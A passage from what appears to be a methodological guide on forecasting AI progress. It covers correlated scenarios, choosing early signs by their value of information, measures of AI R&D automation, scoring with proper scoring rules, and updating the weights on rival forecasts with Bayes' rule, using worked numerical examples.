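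The exact cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers used. Equal treatment means applying the same steps and the same standard of evidence to both sides, and either side may come out larger. Some predicted slowdowns never happened, which is a reason to be careful with proposed causes of slowdowns too.

Events that slow progress and events that speed it up may also be linked. A 10% chance of a pause and a 20% chance that the new design works give a 2% chance of both if the two are independent. But a sudden jump of two years' progress might frighten governments or the companies themselves into pausing. If half of such jumps led to a pause, the chance of both would be 10%. The forecaster should then include "the design works and a pause follows" as a separate scenario in the mixture, with its own score.

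### Naming early signs in advance

After writing the forecast, the forecaster should name observations that would change it, with dates. Otherwise it is easy to treat whatever happens as support for it.

A sign is useful if it has a reasonable chance of appearing and would change the forecast a lot. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, call this the value of information. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecasts if it happened. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The sample is small, though,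 and the measure depends on people's predictions of how they will change their minds, which may be wrong.

For the new design, a sign might be that by the end of June a second company reports the same advantage in a model ten times larger. Suppose this would happen in 70% of the cases where the design works in time and 10% of the cases where it doesn't. The chance of seeing the sign is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%.

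| By the end of June | Chance that the design works in time | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 20% | 19 points |
| The sign appears | 64% | 32 points |
| The sign does not appear | 8% | 15 points |

People tend to skip the third row. Anyone who would raise the forecast on seeing the sign has to lower it if June ends without one. Checking for this sign changes the probability by 19 percentage points on average. Checking for a more dramatic sign, which would raise the probability to 95% but has only a 1% chance of appearing, changes it by 1.5 points on average, so that sign is hardly worth watching for.

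Early signs are less helpful for distant questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes two groups whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The groups expected the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to close about 1.2 points of that gap. Early signs are more helpful for a forecast about next year, because a trial of the method comes only months before the result.

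When the claimed mechanism is AI doing AI research, a single measure is easy to misread. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs and how it divides spending between people and computing. It recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more and more automation just to keep progress at its present pace, so a forecaster should also include at least one measure of results, such as the index itself.

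Sarma and colleagues also suggest rethinking slow timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it does more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating these thresholds as automatic tripwires, since people will argue about whether one has been crossed. In the trials described by Redwood Research, for example, AI agents did what looked like months of work but wrote poor code, so someone who wanted clean code could say the threshold hadn't been crossed. A forecaster can avoid some of these arguments by naming the test and the person who will judge it.

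### Scoring both forecasts

The forecaster should keep the plain trend forecast alongside the combined one and score both on the same date. Wang and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules, under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

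Suppose the question is whether the index will gain more than 28 points. The trend forecaster says 1%, and the forecaster who allowed for the new design says 20%.

| Result | Trend forecaster | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Yes | −4.61 | −1.61 |

If the 20% chance of a break is exactly right, the combined forecast scores 0.43 better on average. But the trend forecaster will still win four times out of five and may look wiser for years. After ten independent forecasts of this kind, there is still an 11% chance that no break has happened and the trend forecaster has won every time. One result is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecast of an unlikely break was good.

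More forecasting questions would help. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on an event that happens once. They describe a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than Metaculus users or Steinhardt did. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

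Results can also change the weights on rival forecasts. Suppose a trend forecast and a detailed model of AI research start with equal weight. If the trend forecast gave the actual result a probability of 40% and the model gave it 10%, Bayes' rule moves the weights to 80% and 20%. Wang and colleagues warn that this method assumes one of the forecasts is true, and that with enough data it puts nearly all the weight on one of them even if both are wrong. After only one or two results, it seems better to move the weights just part of the way to the values Bayes' rule gives.

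Early scores can also change. By August 2026, AI Futures Project had raised its grade for *AI 2027* from 65% to about 70–90%.

The forecaster should also score the steps separately. If the data method works but arrives four months late, the forecaster was right about the idea and wrong about the timing, and the revised forecast should give a new date and keep the old one on record. The biggest gap in the procedure is that the forecaster has to guess what a typical year's ideas are worth. Recording what happened to every candidate, including the failures, would let the forecaster look this up after a few years.
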